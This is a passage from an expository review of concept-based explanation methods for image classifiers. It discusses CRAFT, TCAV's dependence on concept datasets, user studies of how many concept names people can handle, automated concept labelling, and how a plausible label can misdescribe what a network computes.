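2. *Factorise.* It records a layer's activations for every crop in a table A and approximates the table as A ≈ UWᵀ, using no negative numbers. Each column of W is a recurring pattern, and U contains the amount of each pattern in each crop. For example, a crop with activations (2, 2, 2) could consist of one part (2, 1, 0) and one part (0, 1, 2).
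3. *Measure importance.* It multiplies the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network and records how much the output varies. The total Sobol index of a pattern is the share of this variance that the pattern causes, alone or in combination with others. If the output is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers, the patterns get 0.9 and 0.1.
4. *Locate.* An ordinary attribution method traces each pattern back to the pixels, which gives one map per pattern.
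5. *Name.* A reader looks at the crops that contain most of a pattern and decides what they have in common.

Unlike a CRP map of a single channel, a pattern can involve many units, and one unit can belong to several patterns, as the middle unit does in the example. The Sobol index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a pattern counts for or against the class.

The reader again names the patterns. Fel and colleagues write that the patterns for "chain saw" seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. When a network labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel", Fel and colleagues named the two main patterns "dirt" and "ski pants". Someone else might have called the second pattern "padded clothing", and would then expect different pictures to cause the same mistake.

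The researchers repeated Colin and colleagues' experiments, in which people studied a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new photographs. The table gives the percentage of people's predictions that were correct, averaged over the three tests. ACE is an older method that groups image segments by their activations.

| Explanation seen while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
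|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, sample crops only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

For wolves and huskies, CRAFT did 12 percentage points better than the best heatmap. Most of that gain disappeared when people saw only the crops, which show what the pattern is, without the maps that show where it is. For leaves, CRAFT was only about one point ahead of SmoothGrad. The heatmap figures match those Colin and colleagues had already published, so the groups apparently took part at different times, and such a small difference means little.

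The result for foxes is the most informative. Colin and colleagues had argued that heatmaps failed because they show where to look but not what the model responds to there. CRAFT was supposed to show both, but people who saw its explanations still did worse than people who saw none. The crops may have been as hard to tell apart as the foxes, or the network may have had no simple rule for people to learn.

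A separate experiment tested whether the crops for a pattern look alike to people. Participants saw five crops and picked the one that came from a different pattern. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. So people can usually see that the crops belong together, but this doesn't show that they would all choose the same name, or that the network grouped the crops for the reason they have in mind.

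### Adding up the scores of a labelled region

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary heatmap and adds up its scores over regions that already have names. *Easy Interpretation of Image Classification Results with Feature-level Visualization* (Bhati, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for regions such as eyes, ears and body, using maps from LRP or Grad-CAM. For a photograph labelled "Persian cat", a user can see how much the eyes contributed, or compare the eyes with the ears across many photographs. The names come from segmentation labels, so users don't have to guess what a red patch covers. Expert feedback and worked scenarios support the tool, but showing that it helps people understand a model better would require a comparison with plain heatmaps.

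As with the boxes in the semantic match tests, the size of a region can change which feature seems to contribute most. If the eyes cover 2% of a photograph and receive 10% of the attribution, and the body covers 40% and receives 40%, the body has the higher total, but the eyes have five times as much attribution per pixel. A chart of only these two parts would also leave out the remaining 50% of the attribution.

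In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) also traced which internal channels a region's relevance passes through. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, largely through different channels. This is evidence that the network processes the two regions differently, which a region's total relevance alone can't show, although the name "head" still identifies only a location.

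Removing a labelled part is one way to check its total. *PCEvE* (2024) scores the parts of drawings of people, including drawings used to screen for autism. In five of six cases, removing the part with the highest score reduced accuracy more than removing any other part. Removing the face reduced accuracy on drawings from the typically developing group by 25 percentage points.

### The same network with different names

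TCAV and similar methods need a collection of pictures labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the collection changes. They used concepts from two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene.

With the ADE20k collection, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". The researchers also labeled single units of the network by what activates them, and 60 of 123 units received very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

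TCAV had the same problem. For 32 concepts, the researchers compared the vectors from the two collections, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.08, even though each vector identified its concept reasonably well within its own collection. This can change the conclusion. If the gradient is (2, −1), a vector of (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 2 and a vector of (0, 1) gives −1, so the same concept would seem to support the class with one collection and count against it with the other. Kim and colleagues' significance test might not reveal this, because it varies the random pictures but not the concept examples.

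A concept can also be an unlikely basis for a prediction because it is harder to recognise than the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers for the concepts and scored how easy each concept was to learn, with higher scores for easier ones. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3, but the five concepts that explained it all scored lower, from 39.9 for "toilet" to 9.6 for "screen door". The network probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding a screen door. A low score doesn't disprove an explanation, though, because a network might still use a crude, unreliable detector for a difficult concept.

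### How many names people can use

One explanation in the same study uses 37 weighted concepts for the prediction "bedroom". To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and software calculated from their ticks which of four scenes had the highest score. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

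| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. People scored about 35 points lower because they made mistakes about what was in the picture. Even when given a word such as "armchair", they had to decide whether the photograph contained one.

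Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mostly from participants' preferences and the time they needed, since predictions were about as accurate with 8 concepts as with 32. When participants could choose, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. A short list is easier to read, but someone has to decide which concepts to leave out. The study had no group that saw heatmaps, so it can't show whether names work better than colours.

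### Labels from software

Recent systems automate more of the naming. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) generates a list of visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in photographs. It computes a concept vector for each attribute by subtracting the average activations of other segments from those of the segments with that name. The final map combines these vectors with LRP scores and weights each concept by how much blanking out its region lowers the predicted probability.

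Nobody has to collect examples or interpret crops, but the software now makes the choices an analyst would have made. It keeps attributes that occur often and that together cover the object. This rule makes it less likely to keep snow behind a husky, because the snow lies outside the object. The final map also suppresses scores where none of the listed concepts is present. If a classifier used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies, an ordinary heatmap might colour the background, while a map limited to ears, fur and eyes would probably leave it dark. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. Using such concepts might remove those correlations from the explanation, but the model would still rely on them.

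Lists of parts also miss things that networks use. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found concepts in their network that had no equivalent in an existing set of part labels. These included a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face, which is smaller than any labelled part.

They also tried to remove the uncertainty about what a concept contributes. Their network has to pass its information through a layer of concepts, and it is built so that pixel scores add up exactly to a concept's activation and concept contributions add up exactly to the class score. In one photograph, a concept they call "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The method works only for networks built this way, so it can't explain one that a hospital already uses. The name "yellow" also isn't part of the calculation, so the exact sums don't show that it is correct. The researchers report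 that users found their concepts more interpretable than those of other methods, but a concept can be easy to interpret and still have the wrong name.

### A name for the place and a name for the pattern

A label can correctly name a highlighted region but misdescribe what the model computed there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that used a watermark to help it recognise photographs of safes. "Watermark" was the correct name for the highlighted region, but one of the channels involved also helped the network recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs, so "thin pale lines" would describe that channel better. A developer who switched the channel off to remove the watermark shortcut might make the network worse at recognising pumas.

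A correct label can also be too broad. The researchers found four channels that responded to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the channels for round buttons supported the label "remote control", while a channel for the layout of a computer keyboard counted against it. Giving the whole region the segmentation label "buttons" and adding the scores together would show the reader that buttons mattered, but not that their shape and arrangement decided the answer.

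Elisha and colleagues separately measure how well a concept vector matches the activations of segments that carry its name and how well it matches the direction that raises the class score. Passing both tests is better evidence than a plausible label, but the name could still be wrong. If every example of "yellow beak" is yellow, a vector that encodes only the colour could match the segments and raise the score for the bird.

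*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a test in which software combines the sample pictures that explain a class, such as "basketball", into one image and checks whether the network assigns that image to the class. If it does, the samples contain enough of the features the network uses to recognise the class, regardless of what people call them. Testing a name that combines several properties requires pictures that show those properties separately. For "yellow beak", a developer could show the network beaks of other colours and yellow objects that are not beaks.
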